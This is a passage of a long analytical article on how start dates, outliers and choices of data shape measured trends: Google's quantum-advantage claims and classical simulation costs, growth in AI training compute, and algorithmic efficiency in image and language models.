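These numbers don't show that the growth is exponential. An exponential drawn through the 2019 and 2024 values gives 83 qubits for April 2023, and a straight line gives 87. Both are too high, since Google had 70 at most. For October 2026 the exponential gives 131 and the straight line 121, but Google was still using Willow, which has fewer qubits than either. In 2025 it used a 103-qubit processor for the experiment in *Constructive interference at the edge of quantum ergodic dynamics* (2025). Kitson (2026), in *Google improves reliability of quantum computers with more efficient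 technique*, reported that in October 2026 Google cut error rates in preparing reliable quantum states about 40-fold, again on Willow. Other groups' counts were lower. The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) reached 83 qubits in 2024, and Quantinuum has run random circuits on 98.

Neven's argument was about falling error rates, so the number of qubits a chip can use at a given error rate may be a fairer test than the number it has. For a circuit on a flat grid of n qubits, the computation needed to simulate it classically stops growing once the circuit has a few times √n cycles. Making the circuit as hard as possible to simulate therefore takes a number of gates proportional to n × √n, or n^1.5. At a fixed fidelity, the number of gates a chip can run is proportional to 1/ε, where ε is the error rate per gate, so the usable number of qubits is proportional to ε^(−2/3). Halving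 the error rate allows about 1.6 times as many qubits.

Google's two-qubit error fell 3.6-fold between 2019 and 2024, which allows 2.3 times as many qubits. On average the error halved every 2.8 years, so the number of usable qubits, n, would double about every 4.2 years. If errors kept halving at a steady pace, n would grow exponentially and Neven's conclusion would follow. But the first halving took about four years and the next less than two.

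### How the classical comparison changed

For the 2019 experiment, Google estimated that Summit, then the fastest supercomputer, would need 10,000 years to do what its 53-qubit Sycamore chip had done in 200 seconds. *A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) traces how that figure fell. Researchers reached most of the later results with tensor networks, which represent each gate as a small array of numbers linked to its neighbours. A program then multiplies the arrays together one pair at a time. Any order gives the same answer, but a good one avoids enormous intermediate arrays and can take many orders of magnitude less computation than a bad one.

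| Date | Classical time for the 53-qubit task | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 10,000 years | estimate for Summit |
| February 2020 | 195 days | estimate for Summit |
| May 2020 | under 20 days | estimate for a similar cluster |
| March 2021 | 5 days | actual run on 60 graphics processors |
| November 2021 | 15 hours | actual run on 512 graphics processors |
| June 2024 | 86 seconds | actual run on 1,432 graphics processors |

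The May 2020 estimate is from Alibaba's *Classical Simulation of Quantum Supremacy Circuits* (2020). The strings from the March 2021 run were correlated with one another, which made the task easier. The November 2021 run fixed this.

The programmers also took advantage of the chip's noise. A simulation only has to match a fidelity of 0.2%, so it can skip most of the computation. In the November 2021 run, researchers cut eight links in the network. Each cut halved the fidelity and reduced the computation needed. The final fidelity was about 0.4%, still above Sycamore's. The 2024 run carried out only 0.03% of its subtasks and produced three times as many samples as Sycamore in less than half the time.

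Google estimated in 2019 that Sycamore was about 1.6 billion times faster than Summit. Five years later, Sycamore was slower than a cluster of graphics processors, although the chip and its results had not changed. Google's *Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) had already called the classical cost benchmark "a moving target".

*Establishing a New Benchmark in Quantum Computational Advantage with 105-qubit Zuchongzhi 3.0* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2024) re-estimates how much computing it would take to simulate the earlier experiments classically, using one method and one machine, Frontier. It gives one estimate with Frontier's actual memory and another that treats all its disk storage as memory, an unrealistic assumption that favors the classical side. The table shows these results beside each team's original estimate. They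 don't cover Willow, so its row has Google's own figures, including one that assumes unlimited memory.

| Experiment | Original estimate | Frontier's memory | Memory plus disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google 2019, 53 qubits | 10,000 years | 1.6 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| USTC June 2021, 56 qubits | at least 8 years | 5.3 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| USTC September 2021, 60 qubits | 48,000 years | about 6 minutes | 55 seconds |
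| Google 2023, 70 qubits | 50 years | 62 years | 1.1 years |
| Google 2023, 67 qubits | about 10,000 years | 3,600 years | 7.2 years |
| USTC 2024, 83 qubits | 6.4 billion years | 6.4 billion years | 57 million years |
| Google 2024, 103 qubits | 10^25 years | 10^25 years | 300 million years (unlimited memory) |

The trend differs by column. With the original estimates, Google's longest times are 10,000 years in 2019, 10,000 years in 2023 and 10^25 years in 2024, so the advantage doesn't change for three and a half years and then grows by 21 orders of magnitude. With Frontier's memory, the estimated time rises by about 3 orders of magnitude a year up to 2023 and by about 13 a year after that, so the curve bends sharply upward on a log scale. In the last column, the rate rises from 2.3 to 4.6 orders of magnitude a year, a milder bend.

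Even the milder bend depends on ending the second period in December 2024. Google has published no larger random-circuit run since then, and extending the second period to October 2026 makes both periods three and a half years long. The classical computation required then rises by 8.2 orders of magnitude in the first period and 7.6 in the second. That is close to a straight line on a log scale, so the growth looks exponential. A larger run from Google would change this result.

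A series made of original estimates has a built-in upward bend at its recent end, because programmers have had years to find faster classical simulations of the oldest experiment and almost no time to do so for the newest. *Quantum Computational Advantage via 60-Qubit 24-Cycle Random Circuit Sampling* (2021) estimated that simulating USTC's 60-qubit run would take 48,000 years, and within about three years the estimate had fallen to 6 minutes. Using one method for every experiment removes much of this bias, though perhaps not all of it. *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (Sedrakyan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a search of a few minutes for a good order of multiplication overestimates the computation needed by two to five orders of magnitude compared with a long search.

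Their experiment also shows that the difficulty of simulating a quantum chip depends on much more than its number of qubits. They ran random circuits on 61 qubits of an IBM chip. They estimate that Frontier would need 44 seconds to simulate a circuit of 20 cycles, 7 days for 28 cycles and 110 years for 36, after which the time stops rising. IBM's 2023 physics simulation used 127 qubits, more than Willow has, and several groups have since reproduced it on classical computers faster than the quantum chip ran it. Experimenters also redesign their circuits in response to classical simulations. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) describes a revised circuit for a 2026 IBM experiment. The revised circuit appears to be out of reach of the paper's simulation method.

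### The case for the law and the reservations

Neven repeated the claim in *Meet Willow, our state-of-the-art quantum chip*, Google's December 2024 announcement. He expected classical computers to keep improving on the benchmark but wrote that quantum processors were "peeling away at a double exponential rate". The best-supported claim is that the classical computation needed doubles with each added qubit. From 53 to 103 qubits, an increase of 50, it doubled about 52 times in the column most favorable to classical computers. The match is less exact in between, since the 67-qubit run added 14 qubits and 27 doublings, largely because its circuit was deeper.

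Growth over time has much weaker support. The chart of rising computational requirements in Google's 2023 paper includes a dashed doubly exponential line, but according to the caption the line is there "to guide the eye", and it was not fitted to the data.

Andrew Childs, a quantum computing researcher at the University of Maryland, told Quanta Magazine in 2019 that, with both quantum and classical computing improving, "it's hard for me to say it's doubly exponential". Faster classical hardware does little to weaken the law, because if classical speed doubles every two years, five years of progress offset only two or three qubits. Better algorithms can offset far more. The estimated classical run time for Google's 2019 task fell from 10,000 years to 1.6 seconds in five years, which is 37 halvings, including the switch from the Summit supercomputer to Frontier. Google's larger chips added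 about 52 doublings over the same period, so more than two-thirds of the gain disappears when it is measured relative to classical computers.

Childs's objection has become weaker since then. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, notes that the 2019 experiment is still the only random-circuit experiment that anyone has simulated, although USTC's 56-qubit run seems within reach. Under realistic memory assumptions, estimates for Google's 2023 experiments changed by less than a factor of three between 2023 and 2024. Hangleiter would regard any major further progress in classical simulation as a breakthrough, and argues that the quantum advantage is real. Fewer than half of the researchers Hangleiter informally polled agreed, apparently because many remembered the rebuttal of the 2019 claim and had not followed the later experiments.

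Aaronson (2024), in *The Google Willow thing*, accepted Google's estimates but noted that the figure of 10^25 years assumes limited memory. Without that limit, the estimate falls to 300 million years. This is a factor of about 2^55, a bigger difference than the 50 qubits Google added in five years make. He also noted that checking Willow's output directly would take a classical computer as long as simulating it, so Google's researchers estimate the fidelity by extrapolating from smaller or simplified circuits. Aaronson saw no reason to doubt the extrapolation, but most of the run times on a curve of classical run times can now no longer be tested by running the calculation.

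The size of the speedup depends on the task as much as on the classical method. On random circuits, Willow takes five minutes to do what would take a supercomputer 10^25 years, which makes it about 10^30 times faster. Google's 2025 experiment studied how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system, a calculation closer to real physics. According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), one circuit took the chip 2.1 hours and would take a supercomputer 3.2 years, which makes the chip about 13,000 times faster.

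### Measures nearer to use

*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't involve classical computers. The QUOPS score is the number of operations in the largest test circuit that a machine runs successfully. A circuit with w qubits must have between w² and w³ operations, which rules out circuits that are too narrow or too shallow to be useful. The machine succeeds if it scores at least 61% on a measure of how much of the intended computation survives the noise, whereas 0.1% fidelity is enough in random circuit sampling.

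Willow scored 216 operations, using 6 of its 105 qubits. A classical computer can simulate 6 qubits by tracking only 64 amplitudes. IBM's best machine in the comparison scored 204, and Quantinuum's Helios scored 1,504 on 16 qubits. Proctor and colleagues fitted exponentials to older benchmark results, going back to 2018, and found a doubling time of 1.4 years for Quantinuum and 2.1 years for IBM. They expect this growth to level off because the physical qubits' error rate limits the score. Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, would take a score of about 250 million, roughly five orders of magnitude higher than today's. Even if the exponential trends continued, scores would reach that level only between 2050 and 2070.

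Getting there sooner requires logical qubits, which are reliable qubits that an error-correcting code builds out of many unreliable physical ones. On Google's Willow chip, going from a 3×3 grid to 5×5 and then to 7×7 cut the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14 each time. At that rate, a further thousandfold reduction would take about nine more steps, to a 25×25 grid, which needs 1,249 physical qubits for one logical qubit. The error rate falls exponentially with grid size, so if engineers could make the grids grow exponentially with time, the improvement over time would again be doubly exponential.

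For now, logical qubits score lower than physical qubits on the practical measure. Proctor and colleagues made as many as eight logical qubits on Helios, each encoded in seven physical qubits, and the machine scored 40, compared with 1,504 when it used its physical qubits directly. Better software and code design had raised the logical score from 24 on the same hardware. Hangleiter expects the next generation of machines to have 100 logical qubits and to run up to a million operations.

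The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has also been falling. Dowling's 2013 book reported a consensus of about a trillion qubits, though the same passage gives a billion for a machine that could break internet encryption. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that it would take 20 million noisy qubits running for 8 hours. In 2025 Gidney estimated that fewer than a million noisy qubits could do it in less than a week, using about 1,400 logical qubits. As recently as December 2024, Aaronson had estimated that it would take at least 4,000 logical qubits.

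Dividing the number of qubits available by the number required measures how close the goal is. In 2019 Google's chip had about 0.0003% of the 20 million qubits then estimated to be required. Its 2024 chip had about 0.01% of the newer estimate of one million. That is a 40-fold gain, with a factor of 2 from better chips and a factor of 20 from lower estimates. Even if both trends were steady exponentials, the measure would grow only exponentially, because the product of two exponentials is itself exponential. The estimates also show no sign of falling at an accelerating rate. Starting from Dowling's billion, the requirement fell 50-fold in the six years to 2019 and 20-fold in the next six. Starting from the trillion, the slowdown is much sharper.

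Counting qubits also leaves out running time. The 2019 estimate was 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours. The 2025 estimate was a million qubits for about five days, or about 120 million qubit-hours. The qubit count fell by 95%, but qubit-hours fell by only about a quarter, because Gidney's newer method uses fewer qubits for much longer.

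## How start dates, outliers and record lists change a trend: AI training compute

Training compute should be easier to track than quantum advantage, because it is a count of arithmetic operations and doesn't depend on how well anyone can simulate the machine. A figure from 2012 is therefore comparable with one from 2025. But researchers studying overlapping parts of the past decade have reported doubling times from 3.4 months to more than two years. Most of the difference comes from which models they included and which start and end dates they chose.

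The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's *AI and Compute*, published in May 2018, which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That was a 300,000-fold increase over five years, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given about a sixfold increase over the same period.

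Some researchers quote doubling times and others quote yearly growth factors. A quantity that doubles every T months grows 2^(12/T)-fold in a year, and one that grows F-fold in a year doubles every 12 × ln 2/ln F months. The table converts the main disputed rates.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 21.3 months | 1.5-fold | 7-fold |
| 9.9 months | 2.3-fold | 67-fold |
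| 5.7 months | 4.3-fold | about 1,500-fold |
| 5.2 months | 5-fold | about 3,000-fold |
| 3.4 months | 11.5-fold | about 205,000-fold |

The gap between 3.4 and 5.7 months looks small, but after five years it amounts to a factor of about 140.

### How OpenAI chose its models

OpenAI estimated training compute in two ways. When a paper described the network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations. Otherwise, it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the chips' rated speed, assuming they ran at about a third of that speed. For AlexNet, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for one day. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

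The choice of models had a larger effect. The trend was based on 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. Requiring high compute meant selecting models by the quantity under study. OpenAI separately listed recent results that had needed only modest compute, including the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. Google researchers published it in June 2017, four months before AlphaGo Zero, and it had used about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet.

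Leaving it out made sense if the aim was to follow the largest runs, but a trend in the largest runs is very sensitive to its last point. Each row of the next table gives the trend from AlexNet to a single later model, ignoring everything in between. All rows except OpenAI's use the current estimates in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

| Last model | Date | Multiple of AlexNet's compute | Doubling time |
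|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's translation system | September 2016 | 14,000 | 3.5 months |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 16 | 14 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI's estimate | October 2017 | 300,000 | 3.3 months |
| AlphaGo Zero, Epoch AI's estimate | October 2017 | 1,400 | 5.8 months |
| GPT-3, OpenAI's language model | May 2020 | 660,000 | 4.8 months |
| Grok 4, xAI's language model | July 2025 | 1.1 billion | 5.1 months |

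AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero alone give almost exactly the doubling time that OpenAI reported. The last two rows are closer to each other than the earlier ones are, because an unusual final model affects the trend less over a longer period.

Fitting a line to all the points helps, but the points at either end still affect the slope most. Suppose that 15 models are evenly spaced over five years and lie exactly on a trend that doubles every 5.7 months. If the last model instead used 100 times the compute the trend predicts, the fitted doubling time drops to 4.7 months. If the last two did, it drops to 4.0 months. The same outlier in the middle of the series would leave the slope unchanged, and at the beginning it would make growth look slower.

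A series that ends on a record therefore tends to overstate growth. Many series end on one because people are more likely to write about a trend just after a striking new result than during a quiet spell.

### The 2022 reanalysis

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone models published between 1952 and 2022. To be included, most models needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance in performance or a notable use. The researchers used their own judgement for models from 2020 onwards, which had had little time to collect citations. They fitted straight lines on a log scale and found three trends.

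| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
| September 2015 to 2022, large-scale models | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The early trend roughly matches Moore's law. OpenAI found a similar trend in a 2019 addendum, with a doubling time of about two years from 1959 to 2012. Growth sped up around 2010, when researchers began to train deep neural networks on graphics processors. The third trend began with the first version of AlphaGo in late 2015, when large companies started paying for runs that needed 10 to 100 times more compute than usual.

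Most of the speed-up in the growth of AI training compute happened once, around 2010. Since then the doubling time has stayed near half a year for most models. A smooth curve through all seventy years would still look superexponential.

To compare their result with OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues refitted their own data over OpenAI's period.

| Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
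| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| The whole period | 93 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |

The first row uses twice as many models as OpenAI did and nearly reproduces its 3.4-month doubling time, so most of the disagreement comes from the period covered rather than the estimates or the sample size. Moving the start from 2012 back to 2010 changed the result by only a tenth of a month.

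Growth over the whole period was slower than in either part because the trend lines for the two parts don't meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later line starts about 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The few huge runs at the end of 2017 had lifted the end of the earlier line well above the compute most developers were using. A researcher who compared only the two slopes would miss this drop.

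Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed after 2017 or OpenAI had mixed an ordinary trend with a separate group of very expensive projects. They preferred the second explanation because the ordinary trend continued at the same speed and companies' spending had clearly changed. However, they first picked the large-scale models by eye and then set a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. Other reasonable thresholds moved the doubling time for large-scale models only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, but Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident that the two groups are distinct.

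### Two Go programs

Starting a trend from AlphaGo Zero, an exceptional run, also makes later growth look too slow, although growth did slow down. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, added newer models to OpenAI's chart and found that compute in the largest runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times between 2015 and 2018. GPT-3 had used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Lyzhov concluded that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it.

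In 2024 Epoch AI measured how AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master affected the trend. It defined frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute when they came out, and fitted three lines to their compute on a log scale. One was straight, one could bend once, and one could bend and also jump to a new level. The table gives the yearly growth rate for each line, measured after the bend for the last two.

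| Data up to May 2024 | Straight | One bend | Bend and jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| With both AlphaGo programs | 5.3-fold | 3.3-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Without them | 5.3-fold | 4.2-fold | 4.8-fold |

All four fits with a break place it in 2018. Growth slowed whether or not the two programs were included, though including them mainly changed the size of the slowdown. After 2018, the bent line has a doubling time of about 7 months with the programs and about 5.8 months without them. Allowing a jump reduces the slowdown in both cases. Epoch AI left the two programs out of its preferred estimate and summarised recent growth as four to five times a year.

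It left them out because they are unusual as machine learning systems. Most of their compute went into simulated games that produced training data. AlexNet's researchers used existing labelled photographs, so their total included no compute for making data. Whether to count the games depends on how training compute is defined, which may be why the estimates differ so much. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP for AlphaGo Zero, while Epoch AI's current list has 6.5 × 10^20, about 200 times less. On Epoch AI's current figures, AlphaGo Zero was only the fifth-largest run up to its date, and GPT-3 used 480 times as much compute. Compute would then have doubled every 3.5 months between the two, where Lyzhov found almost no growth.

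Epoch AI also fitted a hyperbola. It resampled the frontier data about 1,000 times to see how stable the result was, and a plain exponential did better than the hyperbola every time. For notable models in general, most of which are far from the frontier, the hyperbola did better in 24% of the samples. Epoch AI said it could not rule out an acceleration in this larger group.

Other choices of data changed the growth rate just as much. Training compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from June 2017 to May 2024, but for the ten largest at each date it grew only about fivefold a year after mid-2020. Language models started small and grew faster until they caught up with the largest systems in other fields, then grew at the same pace as those systems. OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone gave a rate of 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% range from 4 to 63.

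The definition of a frontier model also affected the estimated growth rate. Frontier compute grew 3.7-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024 under the 2022 paper's threshold, compared with 5.3-fold under the top-ten rule. Changing the length of the list made little difference, since lists of 5 to 20 models all gave between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year.

### What a record list does to the slope

A record series includes only models that set a new maximum, so it is stricter than a top-ten list. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts one from Epoch AI's database. The series stays flat until someone trains a model with more compute, so its slope depends on when those jumps occur.

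In Epoch AI's list, GNMT set a record of 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP in September 2016. The only new record before mid-September 2019 was 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP, in May 2018. A run of records followed in late 2019 and early 2020, ending with GPT-3 at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The record grew 1.15-fold a year from September 2016 to September 2018, but sixfold a year from May 2018 to May 2020, an overlapping window of the same length.

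The steps partly reflect decisions about when to train and release models. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, quotes the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who explains that companies experiment first to be sure of their methods before paying for a long, expensive run. A company may therefore spend a year on smaller models and then release one several times larger than any before it. After Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, the record did not change for 14 months, until xAI's Grok 3 raised it sevenfold.

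An outlier can also keep later models off a record list. Sevilla and colleagues found seven record-setting models from 2016 to 2022 when they included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and nine when they excluded them, because several later models then became records. Excluding the two programs shortened the fitted doubling time only from 8.5 to 7.5 months, but it changed the uncertainty far more. With them included, the 95% range was 2.3 to 19.3 months. Sevilla and colleagues cautioned against fitting trends to records for this reason.

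The number of models published also affects the record. Suppose the compute of a typical model never changes, and individual models follow a bell curve around it on a log scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The largest of 10 models will on average use about 35 times as much compute as the typical one, and the largest of 100 about 320 times as much. If the number of models published each year rose from 10 to 100, the yearly record would rise about ninefold even though typical compute stayed the same.

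Records also favour overestimates. Suppose two companies each train a model with 10^26 FLOP, and outside researchers put one three times too high and the other three times too low. The record list will then show 3 × 10^26. This matters more for recent models because companies have stopped publishing training details. According to Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, researchers sometimes have to infer a model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. The guide gives its most speculative estimates, including the one for GPT-4, a 90% range from 31 times lower to 31 times higher. The central estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 imply that compute grew 4.5-fold a year between the two. The ends of GPT-4's range would imply growth of 1.3-fold and 15-fold a year.

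Missing models instead lower the slope, so a trend fitted to every model on Epoch AI's list would probably understate recent growth. The list has no entry for GPT-5 or for any Claude model after February 2025. The entries after Grok 4 are mostly openly released models, and the largest of them used about a thirtieth of Grok 4's compute.

Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was still the largest known run in September 2026, according to Epoch AI. If that record were still standing in December 2026, the doubling time since AlexNet would have lengthened from 5.1 to 5.7 months, because the same growth would be spread over more time. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether that would be a slowdown or a gap in the data. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that a run of about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.6 times Grok 4's total, had already taken place, probably for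 Anthropic's Mythos 5.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including the training after the main run. A reply notes that the largest ones may have used more. If both are right, many leading models are well below the record for training compute, and the record is a poor guide to how much compute a strong model needs. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) argues that companies could settle such questions at once by publishing the training compute of every model.

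### Extending the 3.4-month line

If training compute had doubled every 3.4 months, it would have doubled about 45 times in the roughly 153 months between AlexNet in September 2012 and Grok 4 in July 2025. That would have taken it from AlexNet's 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to 1.8 × 10^31 FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about 35,000 times less.

No undisclosed run could close that gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips companies had bought by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, so all of them together would need about 28 years at full speed to complete the run the line predicts for July 2025.

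When GPT-3 came out in May 2020, the trend line calculated from AlexNet was already about 200 times above the model's training compute. Lyzhov put the gap at roughly 100-fold in 2021 and estimated that a training run large enough to close it would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

OpenAI had said in 2018 that cost would eventually limit the trend. It also noted that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, and concluded that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop in the short term. The largest runs then used hardware that cost a few million dollars. But if chips gave 49% more performance per dollar each year, the recent rate, spending on a run would have to grow almost eightfold a year for compute to stay on the trend. Starting from $5 million, it would reach the full trillion dollars in six years.

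In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post revised in February 2019, Garfinkel argued that the faster growth in compute in OpenAI's data was a reason to expect very capable systems later, whereas many people took it as a reason to expect them sooner. He pointed out that AI's past progress was already known, so if more compute had gone into it than people thought, each unit of compute had achieved less. A faster trend would also reach financial and physical limits sooner. He compared AI with drug development, where people treat spending that rises much faster than results as bad news.

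Garfinkel's point about limits held up well, since growth in the largest runs fell to about half of OpenAI's yearly factor. Garfinkel also thought that, without major changes, AI progress would soon slow and leave people underwhelmed. This has not happened. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, while models without that kind of training gained 6 points a year. Compute is only one input, and developers have also learned to get more out of each operation.

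### The current rate and what could change it

The latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), is that training compute for frontier language models, meaning the five largest at each date, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and it has increased about 10,000-fold in total. This growth is exponential, but much slower than the pace OpenAI reported in 2018.

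Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold a year, which matches the growth in compute. If costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a training run would go from $1 billion to $100 billion in less than four years.

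Longer training runs have also contributed to the growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that the time a frontier language model spends in training has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that there is little point in training for more than about nine months. A company that wants the best possible model by a fixed date gets more training time by starting earlier, but it locks in older technology. If better chips and methods together improve training at a rate g, the amount of useful training from a run of length D is proportional to D × e^(−gD), which is largest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress in methods at threefold a year and in chips at 1.35-fold, so g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

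On current trends, training runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% range of August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the growth that came from lengthening runs, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, doubling every 6.5 months. Epoch AI also estimates that longer training has provided about a third of all scaling since 2018. On that estimate, growth would fall to about 2.9-fold a year, because the logarithm of 5 would shrink by a third. Companies could make up for this by training on more chips at once.

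They would then depend more on chip supply, which is growing more slowly than the largest runs. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. For now the leading companies can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If two companies with a 20% share kept growing fourfold a year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

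After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that companies will be investing nearly a trillion dollars a year in AI chips and data centres by the end of 2026. Sustaining fourfold growth in compute from there would require this investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

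## Measuring algorithmic efficiency against a fixed target

Developers can also make progress without more chips, by using better network designs, training methods and data to reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers measure this algorithmic efficiency against a fixed target because they can't count it directly, as they can arithmetic operations. They choose a level of performance, find the least compute anyone had needed to reach it by each date, and fit a trend. If the compute required halves every year, efficiency doubles every year.

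Computer scientists measured algorithmic efficiency against fixed targets long before the current AI boom. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems from companies and universities. Successive versions of commercial software solved them on the same hardware, and the speed doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The growth was close to a plain exponential for more than 19 doublings, a gain of about 700,000-fold, compared with about 1,500-fold for hardware under Moore's law.

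### Image recognition, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, used the accuracy of the neural network AlexNet as their target. For 79.1% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, the correct label was among AlexNet's five guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks on ImageNet and recorded how much compute each had used when it first matched AlexNet. GoogLeNet needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, later designs needed 11, 21 and 25 times less, and EfficientNet, in 2019, needed 44 times less. Efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

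The measured gain depends on training details. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the photographs. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also adjusted the schedule that controls how quickly a network changes during training, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks two- to fourfold.

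Efficiency improved at very different rates on other targets. In machine translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute than a system from three years earlier, which means efficiency doubled every six months. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 became five times more efficient in two months, doubling every 25 days, although that was the work of a single team.

The method also doesn't measure the progress that first made a target reachable. AlexNet was the first system to reach the accuracy used as the target, so it starts with an efficiency of 1, however much compute older methods would have needed. Hernandez and Brown guess that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to match DeepMind's AlphaGo could have taken a thousand times more compute, or more than that.

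### Language models, 2012 to 2023

Epoch AI's best-known study of efficiency is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). It collected published results for more than 400 models, about 231 of which were reported in enough detail to use. It measured performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next word of a text more accurately.

Too few models had the same loss for a simple line through the cheapest ones, so the researchers fitted an equation to all of them. In its simplest form it is

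L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters), D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. The researchers then replaced N and D with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with the publication date. A 2022 model with a given N and D can therefore have a lower loss than a 2018 model of the same size. Compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of the two effective quantities add up to the growth rate of efficiency.

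The researchers tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result. Their preferred version gave a doubling time for algorithmic efficiency of 6.1 months, with a 90% range of 3.3 to 11.3. Pooling the versions gave 7.5 months, which they rounded to eight, with a range of about 2 to 22 months. That range corresponds to growth of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold per year.

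The equation assumes a constant growth rate, so it can't show a doubling time that shrinks gradually. The researchers tested for a single change of speed by splitting the data at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after every split, but only slightly, except for the 2017 split, the year the Transformer appeared. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

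The pooled rate implies that efficiency grew about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but nobody has observed a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues note that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, partly because nobody trained very large models with the early methods.

The equation also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this assumption clearly false. If the laboratories with the most compute also had the best methods, the equation could not reliably separate the effects of the two advantages. The economist Parker Whitfill says the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than the study's estimate.

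### Faster estimates from newer models

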